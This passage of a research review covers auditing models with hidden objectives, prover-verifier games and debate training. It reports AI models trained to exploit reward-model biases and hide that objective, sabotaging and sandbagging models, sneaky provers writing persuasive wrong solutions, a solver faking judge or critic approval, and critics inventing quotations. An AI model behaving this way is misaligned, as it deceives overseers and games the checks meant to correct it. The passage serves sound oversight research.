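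Team 4 came close at times. For instance, the model's ratings of its own sycophancy averaged 8.5 out of 10. But the team identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. Without the data, they could not rule out that someone had trained each odd behaviour into the model directly.

The times are poor evidence about the value of SAEs. Teams 1 and 2 began as one team, which the organisers split after a member in New York solved the game before most colleagues in California were awake. A researcher who tried the game earlier, with a prototype model and the same access, failed to solve it in nine hours. Access to data better explains who won, because all three teams that had it succeeded and Team 3 never used the weights. The game could still be won without data, because Team 3's prefilled answers revealed the Oxford study and the model would describe that study when asked.

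### Which techniques work

After the game, Marks and colleagues tested eight techniques themselves. They already knew the answer, so they had to guess whether a blind auditor would have thought of the same queries.

| Technique | Result |
|---|---|
| Keyword search of the data | Some general terms such as "AI model" work, but most descriptions of a bias fail |
| Search of the data by meaning | Team 1's sentence brings up an invented document in 20th place |
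| Prefilled answers | 11% mention reward models or RLHF, and 16% describe specific learned behaviours |
| Text outside the assistant's role | 11.4% of narrations about the assistant reveal the biases, as do 1.2% of conversations in which the model also writes the user's part |
| Most active SAE features | A bias feature ranks as high as 6th out of a million on Team 1's sentence |
| SAE features that cause a behaviour | Finds bias features, but only with settings that are not obvious |
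| SAE features tied to the assistant's role | Of 83 features active in over 90% of conversations, two concern the biases |
| Random noise in the activations | Under 1% of answers reveal the secret |

The 1.2% is less impressive given that the model produced text about the biases 2.4% of the time with no prompt, probably because it had recently trained on documents about them.

The search by meaning weakens the most striking result of the game. It compared texts using a small outside model, without using the audited model, yet the sentence that led Team 1 to the documents also found them this way. Team 1's feature may therefore have responded to the topic of badly behaved AI without revealing anything hidden in the model. SAEs did help in other cases. When the model answered a question about wedding rings by mentioning that gold has atomic number 79, one of the planted habits, a bias feature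 ranked 18th. Searching the data for demonstrations like this one usually failed because they don't refer to AI.

### An open copy of the model

Outside researchers could not study the Haiku model freely, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built and released a copy based on the open model Llama 3.3 70B (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). They used the same documents but a simpler training method, direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a reward model. In each pair, the "better" answer exploited more biases. A final round used pairs in which one answer revealed the objective and the other concealed it.

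The two teams count the biases differently. Marks and colleagues divide 52 biases into 47 for training and 5 held back. Sheshadri and colleagues also describe 52 in the documents but then refer to 51, with 46 for training and 5 held back. The missing one is probably the bias about concealment, which had its own stage of training.

The Llama copy reveals its biases less readily than the original Haiku model. An automated questioner almost never got it to mention them, even when the questioner already knew the biases or could prefill answers. Narration and writing the user's part, which had worked on the Haiku model, also failed almost completely. However, an SAE trained on the ordinary Llama model, without any of the invented documents, contained a feature that was active exactly where the copy exploited a bias, for example where it added a country's population in brackets. The feature was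 also active on the invented documents. Nobody has tested whether a blind auditor would understand this feature, and in the ordinary model it mostly responds to technical and scientific text.

Asking the copy about itself is also unreliable because a denial may reflect an inability to report on itself as well as concealment. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked the copy and the ordinary Llama model 22 yes/no questions about hidden objectives and training, and found that neither could report reliably on itself. But inability can't fully explain the denials, because the copy readily explained its biases before its concealment training.

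### Comparing word probabilities

An auditor who has both the finished model and the one it started from can compare them. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare the models' logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities for the next token. They run both models on the same ordinary web text. At each position, they subtract the original model's logits from the finished model's and record the 100 tokens with the largest increases. They then rank tokens by how often they were recorded. About 1,000 texts, with 30 positions in each, are enough.

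This can pick up changes too small to notice in the model's answers. If a logit rises by 2 and the others stay the same, a rare token becomes about seven times as likely. A token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would still almost never appear, but the same rise at thousands of positions would stand out in the ranking.

On the Llama copy, the top tokens were forms of "AI". "Kotlin", a programming language, came fifth, "chocolate" eighth and "atomic" eleventh, and each matches a planted bias. The tokens found depended on the text used. Multilingual text brought up words for colours, which match a held-back bias about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems brought up "odds", which matches a bias about how to write probabilities. Kocher and colleagues say in different places that the method finds roughly, at least or more than a third of the 52 biases, so about 17 or 18. In their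 main table, they match tokens to 13 of them as examples.

These tokens are only leads to investigate. "Kotlin" appears because the invented reward models penalize one feature of that language, but the token alone doesn't identify the feature or show that the model avoids it. The method takes few resources and doesn't require guessing what to look for, so it makes sense as an early step in an audit. Kocher and colleagues did not test whether it helps anyone win the game.

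### Automated auditors

Human auditors can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start afresh each time, so researchers can measure how often it wins. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave an agent tools for chatting with the Haiku model, searching its training data and reading SAE features. A single agent won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on early ideas, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Only four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of winning, would include at least one win 43% of the time, so the many agents probably made similar mistakes, or the combining step often failed to recognise a correct answer. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so it may win less often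 on other models.

The newest result on this model comes from natural language autoencoders (NLAs), a method developed by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026). The method trains two copies of a language model together. One copy turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. The first copy gets more reward for a closer reconstruction, so it learns to put more of the activation's content into words, which an auditor can then read.

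According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with NLAs won the game 12–15% of the time without access to the training data. Without NLAs, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The 12–15% rate is close to the earlier agent's 13%, but the task was harder because the earlier agent could search the data. NLAs invent details, such as phrases that never appeared in the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes and check them by other means.

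### What the game adds to audits of single responses

A response-level auditor might flag an unwanted square of chocolate in a lasagne recipe. The developer could then train away habits like this one by one, without discovering that the model would adopt a new one as soon as it read that reward models favor it. In the game, a team has to find the common cause of these habits, which also helps it predict what the model will do in untested situations. An auditor that reads reward model activations, like the one Beigi and colleagues train, would help little here, because the biases are invented and no real reward model has them.

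Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, tested how well exploits by the Llama copy can be detected from single responses. They trained a small set of extra weights that switches on only after the model has answered and makes it review its own answer honestly. None of the training examples contained a planted bias. The reviewer caught 96.6% of answers that exploited a bias and cleared 95.3% of the others. Without the extra weights, the copy never reported an exploit. The ordinary Llama model, reading the same answers, caught 46.1% and cleared 98.3%, so about half of the exploits could be detected from the text alone. The reviewer may have caught more because it had access to information inside the copy. Some reviews support this explanation, as they stated the cause outright, for instance that the reward model favours mentions of country populations.

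Dietz and colleagues compare their 96% overall accuracy with "near 0%" for earlier work, but the earlier figure measures how often the copy confesses, not how often auditors succeed. A model that never confesses would be right half the time on Dietz and colleagues' evenly split test. They also report only the best result from two to four review instructions for each version, which somewhat inflates the accuracy.

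The game involved a single, flawed model, so it could not show how often auditors would accuse a sound one. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, which probably made them much easier to catch. Kocher and colleagues report that in a game about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests, the auditors classified only one of five models correctly.

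### Is a planted objective too easy to find?

The main objection to these results is that an objective planted by researchers may be easier to find than one that develops on its own. Marks and colleagues largely accept this. Their training documents describe the objective explicitly, which probably made the model more likely to state it and made related SAE features easier to find. Three teams had some of those documents in their data, and the documents were next to one another, so finding one meant finding several. In an ordinary training run, the cause of a flaw may be spread over millions of examples, none of which describes it. Kocher and colleagues cite a related argument that training on a narrow topic leaves traces too clear for such models to serve as realistic tests.

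Other parts of the design may have made the game harder. The model was trained to resist questions about its own flaws, which few developers would do. Team 4 failed after more than 70 researcher-hours, which shows that the game was not trivial for people who could only send prompts. This is little evidence that the game was hard for the three teams that had the data.

The later audits answer part of the objection. Agents with NLAs won without access to the documents, and the NLAs had been trained only on generic text. Diff Mining does not need the documents either, and in separate tests on a small model it still identified the training topic when the data contained two parts ordinary text to one part planted text. But both methods were tested on models trained on explicit descriptions of the objective. The NLAs may have described the objective so clearly because the documents already had,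 and the "AI" tokens that Diff Mining found may reflect the documents' subject rather than the model's behaviour. Nobody has yet repeated the game with a model that learned to favour reward models' preferences without being trained on descriptions of them.

Flaws that nobody planted provide a different kind of evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to English prompts. NLA texts suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The case shows that the method can trace a natural flaw to its cause, but the symptom was obvious from the start, and such successes cannot show how many flaws the auditors missed.

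Researchers can measure how often an auditor misses flaws only if they know the flaws are there, so they still have to plant some and check that the planting worked. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports this check for 13 models from AuditBench, a public collection of models with planted behaviours. A model passed if it showed its behaviour on more than 50% of prompts designed to trigger it, and if that rate was more than 20 percentage points above the original model's. Only seven passed. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, the behaviour may have been too weak to find, so counting that as a miss could understate the auditor's ability.

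## Training a verifier against misleading provers

In the methods described so far, an auditor has to judge the policy's answers even when they are hard to check. A prover-verifier game trains a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, can check. It also trains the verifier on wrong solutions designed to fool it.

### Interactive proofs

The idea comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover makes a claim, and a weak but trusted verifier questions it before accepting or rejecting the claim. A sudoku gives the flavour: solving a hard one takes a lot of work, but anyone can check a completed grid. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, state the two standard requirements:

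- completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with probability at least 1 − ε_c
- soundness: if the claim is false, no prover convinces the verifier with probability above ε_s

The system is valid if ε_c + ε_s is below 1. Suppose a verifier accepts true claims 90% of the time (ε_c = 0.1) and false ones at most 20% of the time (ε_s = 0.2). Running the exchange three times independently and taking the majority verdict raises the acceptance rate for true claims to 97% and lowers the maximum rate for false ones to about 10%.

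Completeness requires only one prover that can convince the verifier of a true claim, while soundness must hold against every possible prover, including ones nobody has trained. Soundness is therefore a much stronger property than a low error rate on a test set. It is also hard to achieve when the verifiers are people. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may misjudge even a prescribed check, and that an honest language model may fail to answer a fair question.

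### Why the verifier should commit first

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) replaced both the prover and the verifier with neural networks that learn. Given a yes/no problem, the prover sends one message and the verifier answers. The verifier's loss is −log of the probability it gives to the correct answer, and the prover's loss is −log of the probability the verifier gives to "yes", whether or not "yes" is correct. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is yes and compete when it is no.

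Whether this training produces a trustworthy verifier depends on which player commits to a strategy first and when the players see the problem. Anil and colleagues analyzed all eight possible orders.

| Order | What can go wrong at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Verifier sees the problem before choosing a strategy (four orders) | It can output the answer to that problem without learning to check anything |
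| Prover, then verifier, then problem | The prover does best by sending uninformative messages |
| Both at once, then problem | The verifier may ignore all messages, and neither player can improve on this alone |
| Verifier first, then prover and problem in either order | Nothing |

A prover that has to commit first gains by sending uninformative messages. Suppose half of the correct answers are yes. If the prover's messages reveal nothing, the verifier says yes with probability 0.5, and the prover's average loss is 0.69. If the messages let the verifier say yes with probability 0.99 when that is correct and 0.01 when it is not, the prover's average loss rises to 2.31.

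When the verifier commits first, the outcome is a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the verifier chooses its strategy knowing that the prover will play its best reply. Anil and colleagues prove that, if the verifier has a complete and sound strategy available, a pair of strategies is such an equilibrium if and only if it is complete and sound. Once the verifier commits to a sound rule, the prover can gain only by sending real proofs. The verifier benefits from committing, as the inspector does in the inspection game.

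One test used small images of red and blue squares, each containing one plus sign. The verifier had to identify the colour of the plus but could see only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to tell it where to look. After training, the prover sent the location of the plus when its colour supported a yes. Otherwise, the prover sent the most convincing patch it could find, which the verifier rejected.

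Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by optimising the messages directly. The verifier rejected all of the false claims under the first attack and 99% under the second. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none. (Their table calls these figures precision, but a precision of zero is impossible for a verifier that accepts every true claim, as this one did. The text also calls them specificity, the share of false claims rejected, which fits.)

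### Helpful and sneaky provers

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported the founding experiment with language models. A prover wrote worked solutions to school mathematics problems, and a verifier judged whether each solution reached the right answer. The prompt gave the prover either a helpful role, which was to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, or a sneaky role, which was to write incorrect solutions that the verifier would accept.

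Let v be the verifier's score for a solution, from 0 to 1, and let q be 1 if the solution fits the prover's role and 0 if it doesn't. The prover's reward r(v, q) has to meet two conditions:

- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores, so a solution that fits the role always earns more than one that does not
- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂, so among solutions that fit the role, the more convincing one earns more

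The verifier minimises a classification loss that weights helpful and sneaky solutions equally. The loss is zero only if every correct solution in this mixture scores 1 and every incorrect one scores 0.

Under these rules, Kirchner and colleagues prove that a verifier-leading equilibrium is equivalent to completeness and soundness together. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier always accepts them. If the verifier gave some wrong solution a score above zero at equilibrium, the sneaky prover would get a higher reward by switching to that solution, so it can't have been playing its best response. Likewise, a helpful prover that got a problem wrong could get a higher reward by solving it correctly.

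The theorem assumes that the provers can produce any solution and that every problem has at least one right and one wrong solution. Real language models only roughly meet the first condition, and training does not reliably find an equilibrium, as Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem also does not limit the verifier's ability. A verifier that could solve every problem would satisfy the theorem without reading the reasoning, so the theorem does not establish that solutions become easier to check. In practice, whether they do depends on the verifier being too weak to find the answers alone.

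### The training rounds

Both players came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 synthetic problems to a standard set and split the total in half, so that the two players never trained on the same problem. Each round had three steps:

1. Train a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using the same Bradley-Terry loss as a reward model.
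2. Freeze the verifier and train a new prover in both roles with PPO.
3. Add the prover's solutions to the data for the next round's verifier.

The verifier's data always included solutions from earlier rounds, which serve the same purpose as ARA's replay buffer.

The prover reward that worked best violates both of the theorem's conditions. For each problem and role, it subtracts the average verifier score from every solution's score. A solution above the average gets this relative score as its reward if it fits the role, and the negative of it if it doesn't. Every other solution gets −1. For example, if four solutions by the helpful prover have relative scores of 3, 0.5, −1 and −2.5, and only the first and third are correct, their rewards are 3, −0.5, −1 and −1, so the second solution, which is wrong, gets a higher reward than the third, which is correct but unconvincing.

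A reward that followed the conditions more closely gave worse results. It equalled the verifier's score for any solution that fitted the role and −2 for any other. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of the errors. In support of this, a very small classifier could easily tell the roles apart throughout training with this reward. With the better reward, it could do so early on, but its accuracy was close to chance by the last round. An auditor in ARA could also learn to recognise style instead of exploitation.

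The wrong solutions became subtler over the rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In an early sneaky solution, the prover set up the problem correctly but multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. Two rounds later, it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya and did the remaining arithmetic correctly, reaching 75 instead of 45.

### Accuracy, robustness and human checking

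Training the prover only to get the right answer produced the highest accuracy, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Training it to write checkable solutions resulted in lower accuracy, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracy as 60% after the game and 80% after training for correctness alone. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that the game achieved half the improvement of correctness training, which would put the starting model at about 40%.

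To measure legibility, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. Contractors made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the correctness-only prover as on less optimised ones. With the helpful prover, their accuracy and speed improved over the rounds and finally matched those for the starting model. This improvement is the most important result, because the training never used human judgements of clarity. But the time limit may exaggerate the difference between the provers, since even a clear solution is hard to read in 45 seconds if it is long.

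The evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness could have lowered their accuracy on the later rounds.

The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers against each frozen verifier, using three different rewards. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attacker after the initial round found an exploit within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept working until round 4. These tests used particular attackers with a fixed budget, so they fall well short of establishing soundness.

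The gap in ability between prover and verifier also can't be too large or too small. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute was apparently too weak to check the work, and training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, and the prover's solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, but they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

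They also tried removing the roles and rewarding the prover only for its verifier score, as in ordinary RLHF. After each round, they retrained the verifier on the resulting right and wrong solutions. This usually made the verifier more robust to the same kind of training, but contractors in the pilot were not significantly better at judging the solutions. Training against a verifier may therefore not make solutions legible unless it also rewards the prover for being right.

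### What later work changed

Kim and Lee avoid the legibility tax by splitting the prover into a solver and a translator. They first train the solver only for correctness and freeze it. A faithful translator then rewrites each solution so that the verifier can check it, and earns reward only if it keeps the solver's answer. A sneaky translator argues for wrong answers. If the solver was wrong, the faithful translator loses reward for being more convincing than average, which discourages it from making wrong answers persuasive.

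Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translators and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. Accuracy on 1,024 test problems was 9.6% before training. After training, the solver reached 57.0%, the translator 56.9%, and an ordinary prover-verifier game only 22.3%. The ordinary game therefore kept 27% of the improvement from correctness training, compared with half in OpenAI's experiment. Kim and Lee note that its prover had no room to reason before writing a proof, which may explain part of the game's low accuracy. They ran no human study, so they have shown that translation preserves accuracy but not that people find the translations easier to check. A translation is a new argument for the solver's answer, and it need not reveal how the solver reached it.

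Other work changes how the players interact. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the link between equilibria and valid proofs breaks down without the restrictions that Anil and colleagues place on the players' strategies. They propose letting the verifier ask questions over several rounds, which in theory allows it to check a wider class of problems than a single message does. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses several rounds with a language model that wasn't specially trained as a verifier. This worked well on difficult chemistry and physics questions that the verifier knew enough about, but such a verifier may reject sound arguments or miss flawed ones near the limit of its knowledge. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) applies the roles to models that search for evidence, and replaces the trained sneaky player with random noise added to the evidence.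 Noise takes less compute, but it isn't targeted at the verifier's particular weaknesses.

### From provers to attackers and auditors

The roles correspond closely to those in ARA, the auditing game of Beigi and colleagues.

| Prover-verifier game | Auditing game | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaky prover | Attacker | The sneaky prover must be wrong according to an answer key, while the attacker must score highly with a reward model |
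| Verifier | Auditor | The verifier reads the solution, while the auditor reads the reward model's activations |
| Helpful prover | Policy trained afterwards | The helpful prover trains in every round, while the policy trains once against a frozen auditor |

An answer key makes the game much easier to run. A developer can reward the sneaky prover only for wrong answers and label all of its solutions accurately. Beigi and colleagues have only preference data, so they have to infer which responses are exploits. But a developer with an answer key can already reward correct answers directly, so the verifier is most useful if what it has learned carries over to problems without known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hoped for such transfer but trained on only one kind of problem and did not test for it. Their key also covers only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through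 faulty reasoning counts as correct.

When a verifier reads text, a person can follow the same evidence, and a developer can use the method without any reward model. Activations may reveal differences that the text hides, but an auditor's verdict based on them gives a human reviewer little to check.

The two games also produce different kinds of response. A response that passes ARA's gate may still be hard for a person to assess, whereas checkability training rewards the prover for setting out its reasoning so that a weaker reader can find mistakes. That suits mathematics and code, where a solution can include its own justification. It is less clear what a checkable proof would look like for advice or a story, where a reward model's errors often involve tone or length. For such tasks, ARA's screening may be the only option of the two.

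### Rewinding the prover

A learned verifier is only as reliable as the attacks used to train and test it. Some recent work returns to proofs that are sound against every prover. Classical interactive proofs apply to computations with an exact mathematical description, but supervising a language model often involves human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) therefore studies computations that can consult an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can inspect, such as a human expert or a large database. Debate can also handle oracles, but it assumes that one of two competing models is truthful.

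No efficient proof system works for every such computation. If the output depends on all of a million expert answers, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be robust, meaning that its output stays the same if up to a share ε of the oracle's answers change. If the prover claims a wrong output, its record of the computation must then contain more than a share ε of wrong answers, and random checks will probably find one. With ε = 0.1, the chance that 18 checks all miss is at most 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%.

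These checks work only if the prover cannot adjust its record as the questions arrive. The record is too long to read in full, so the verifier has to ask the prover for individual entries, and a dishonest prover could tailor each reply to the earlier questions. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) solve this by rewinding the prover, which is possible because the overseer controls the computer it runs on. The overseer saves the prover's state just after the prover has fixed its record, asks for one entry, then restores the saved state and asks for another. The prover has no memory of the earlier question, so its replies are as consistent as if it had written the whole record in advance.

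Guan and colleagues prove that an honest prover always convinces the verifier, and that a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most 1/3, however much computing power it has. Ten independent runs reduce that bound to about 1 in 59,000. The number of oracle checks in each run depends on ε, not on the size of the computation. The honest prover's work grows linearly with that size, and the proof needs no cryptography. The protocols of Chen and colleagues, which do not use rewinding, either require more work from the verifier or rely on cryptographic assumptions.

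In their experiment, the oracle was a small image classifier that predicted a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and took a majority vote. As the number of votes rose from 256 to about 67 million, the verifier's median number of oracle checks stayed between 74 and 80. For the largest votes, the prover took about 60 times as long as direct computation, which was unusually fast here because the classifier's outputs were already stored in a table. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images with fairly clear majorities and point out that the verifier could have estimated such a vote without a prover by sampling about as many outputs as it checked. The experiment therefore tests how much computation the method needs rather than how useful it is.

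Robustness is a strong assumption for the tasks that motivate this work. Chen and colleagues give the example of a legal contract whose every passage must be correct. If one passage in 1,000 is bad, changing a single answer reverses the verdict, so the verifier would have to check every passage. They suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. That protects against careless mistakes, but with five people per passage, changing three answers out of 5,000 would still reverse the verdict. An exploit confined to one line of a long program poses the same problem.

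The proof also fails if the model can store information that rewinding does not erase. An agent that can write to an outside file or send a message could leave itself a note about the earlier questions. The saved state must include the source of any randomness the model uses. The oracle must also give the same answer to the same question every time, which people do not always do. For a general computation, the verifier also has to process the full description once in advance, but it can reuse the result for new inputs.

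A proof can establish that a model correctly carried out a specified procedure for consulting experts, but someone has to write that procedure first, which is probably the hardest part. Most responses that a reward model scores don't follow such a procedure, so developers still have to judge them with a learned verifier or auditor.

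## Using a critic to keep the judge reliable

A developer without an answer key or a written procedure may have only a judge to score responses, and a policy trained against a judge learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Debate adds a critic, a second player that earns reward by persuading the judge that a response is wrong. The critic can train alongside the policy, so it may learn about new exploits as they appear.

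### The original proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that people cannot judge directly. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and a model learns it by playing against itself (self-play). After training, users can get the answer without the debate.

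The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one example, two agents debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds better until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each agent raises only the point it considers most damaging to the other side, so if both choose well, the judge can rely on a short debate instead of a full comparison of the two places.

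Complexity theory gives a more exact version of the argument. Let H be a judge that can run only checks whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. The table shows how debate extends the range of questions that H can settle.

| Statements | The judge's answer is yes if | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) is true | P, which the judge can answer alone |
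| One | some statement x makes H(q, x) true | NP, where the judge can check a supporting argument |
| Two | some x makes H(q, x, y) true for every reply y | Σ₂P, where an argument must survive any one reply |
| Many, growing as a fixed power of the length of q | the first agent can win against any replies | PSPACE, which covers anything computable in a modest amount of memory, however long it takes |

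Irving and colleagues illustrate the last row by counting primes. Suppose one agent claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. It must also state how many lie in each half. If it correctly gives four for 1 to 8, it has to give three for 9 to 16, which is one too many. The opponent picks that half, and the first agent has to split it again. After four splits, the dispute is about a single number, such as whether 15 is prime. The judge only has to add small numbers and check whether that one number is prime. The same debate about all the numbers up to a trillion would take about 40 splits. If the first agent had told the truth, its opponent would have had no false half to pick.

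This result assumes perfect play by agents with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy. In practice, an honest agent might not have enough computing power to defend a true answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces protocols in which the agent arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even if it can use only efficient strategies.

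Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each image and named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name its false digit in advance, because it could then change its answer during the game. The players chose pixels by searching through possible moves, so the experiment did not test whether training would find good strategies.

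A critic might not keep the judge reliable. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both agents become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again. An inspection game can cycle for the same reason. Irving and colleagues also worry that people may not abandon a false belief even when an agent refutes it.

In the original game, both agents may give the same true answer, so neither has to lie. In most recent experiments, a solver instead proposes a solution and a critic responds to it. If the critic is rewarded only for getting the solution rejected, it can earn reward on a correct solution only by misleading the judge.

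### Debate with a frozen judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this version at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge supplies the reward. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself, and the policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

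The same policy acts as both solver and critic. The solver reasons privately, then writes a visible solution, and the critic reads that solution and writes a short critique. The judge reads the solution and the critique, then votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is correct. The solver's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r, so six votes out of eight give the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Known answers were used only to measure the results.

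Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a decline in the agreement between the judge's verdicts and the truth. They measure agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that it rejects. The MCC is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 60 of these and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. The MCC is then 0.64. If the solver becomes so persuasive that the judge accepts 69 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.20, while the share of accepted solutions rises from 66% to 96%. The share of right verdicts would give a weaker warning because it falls only from 84% to 72%.

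Without a critic, the solver's reward rose while the MCC fell steadily, and accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the reward came from the known answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the known answers.

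The size of this improvement is uncertain. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent. They also pooled three runs without a critic and four debate runs with different critic settings. Only one run used the known answers as its reward. If its true peak were 75.9%, the lower end of its estimated range, debate would have closed about two thirds of the gap.

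The stability is more useful than the extra two points, because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

### What the solver and the critic learned

Without a critic, the solver learned to impersonate the judge or a critic, adding fake approval from them to its solutions. About 90% of solutions contained such approval by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%.

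In one problem, nine letters arrive during the day, each is placed on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The solver assumed that letter 9 arrives right after lunch and is typed first, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 already or may receive it at any point in the afternoon. The solver also wrote that the critic could find no flaws, although this run had no critic, and the judge accepted the solution. Over training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

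In the debate runs, the solver did not develop this habit, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which often convinced the judge. It also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem's numbers had to be real, but this rarely won a majority of votes.

The critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because the reward favoured attacking. The reward also overrode a harmful prompt. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower but recovered to a similar peak. They suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win. This is a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might not change as easily.

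The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs with no word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. A judge that rejects every solution gives the solver almost nothing to learn from. Kenton and colleagues therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer critiques in proportion to the excess. Accuracy changed in a similar way under all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The researchers think critics will probably exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. But a strict limit can leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error.

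### Weaker judges

To study a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. The MCC fell most without a critic, less with one, and least when the solver could also reply to the critique. With this reply, accuracy nearly matched the normal judge's accuracy with a critic alone. In preliminary runs, a reply had not helped the normal judge.

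The players argued dishonestly, however. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver answered with capital letters and accusations. The judge still seemed to give more weight to the mathematics when it was given the solver's reply, perhaps because each player's bluster partly offset the other's.

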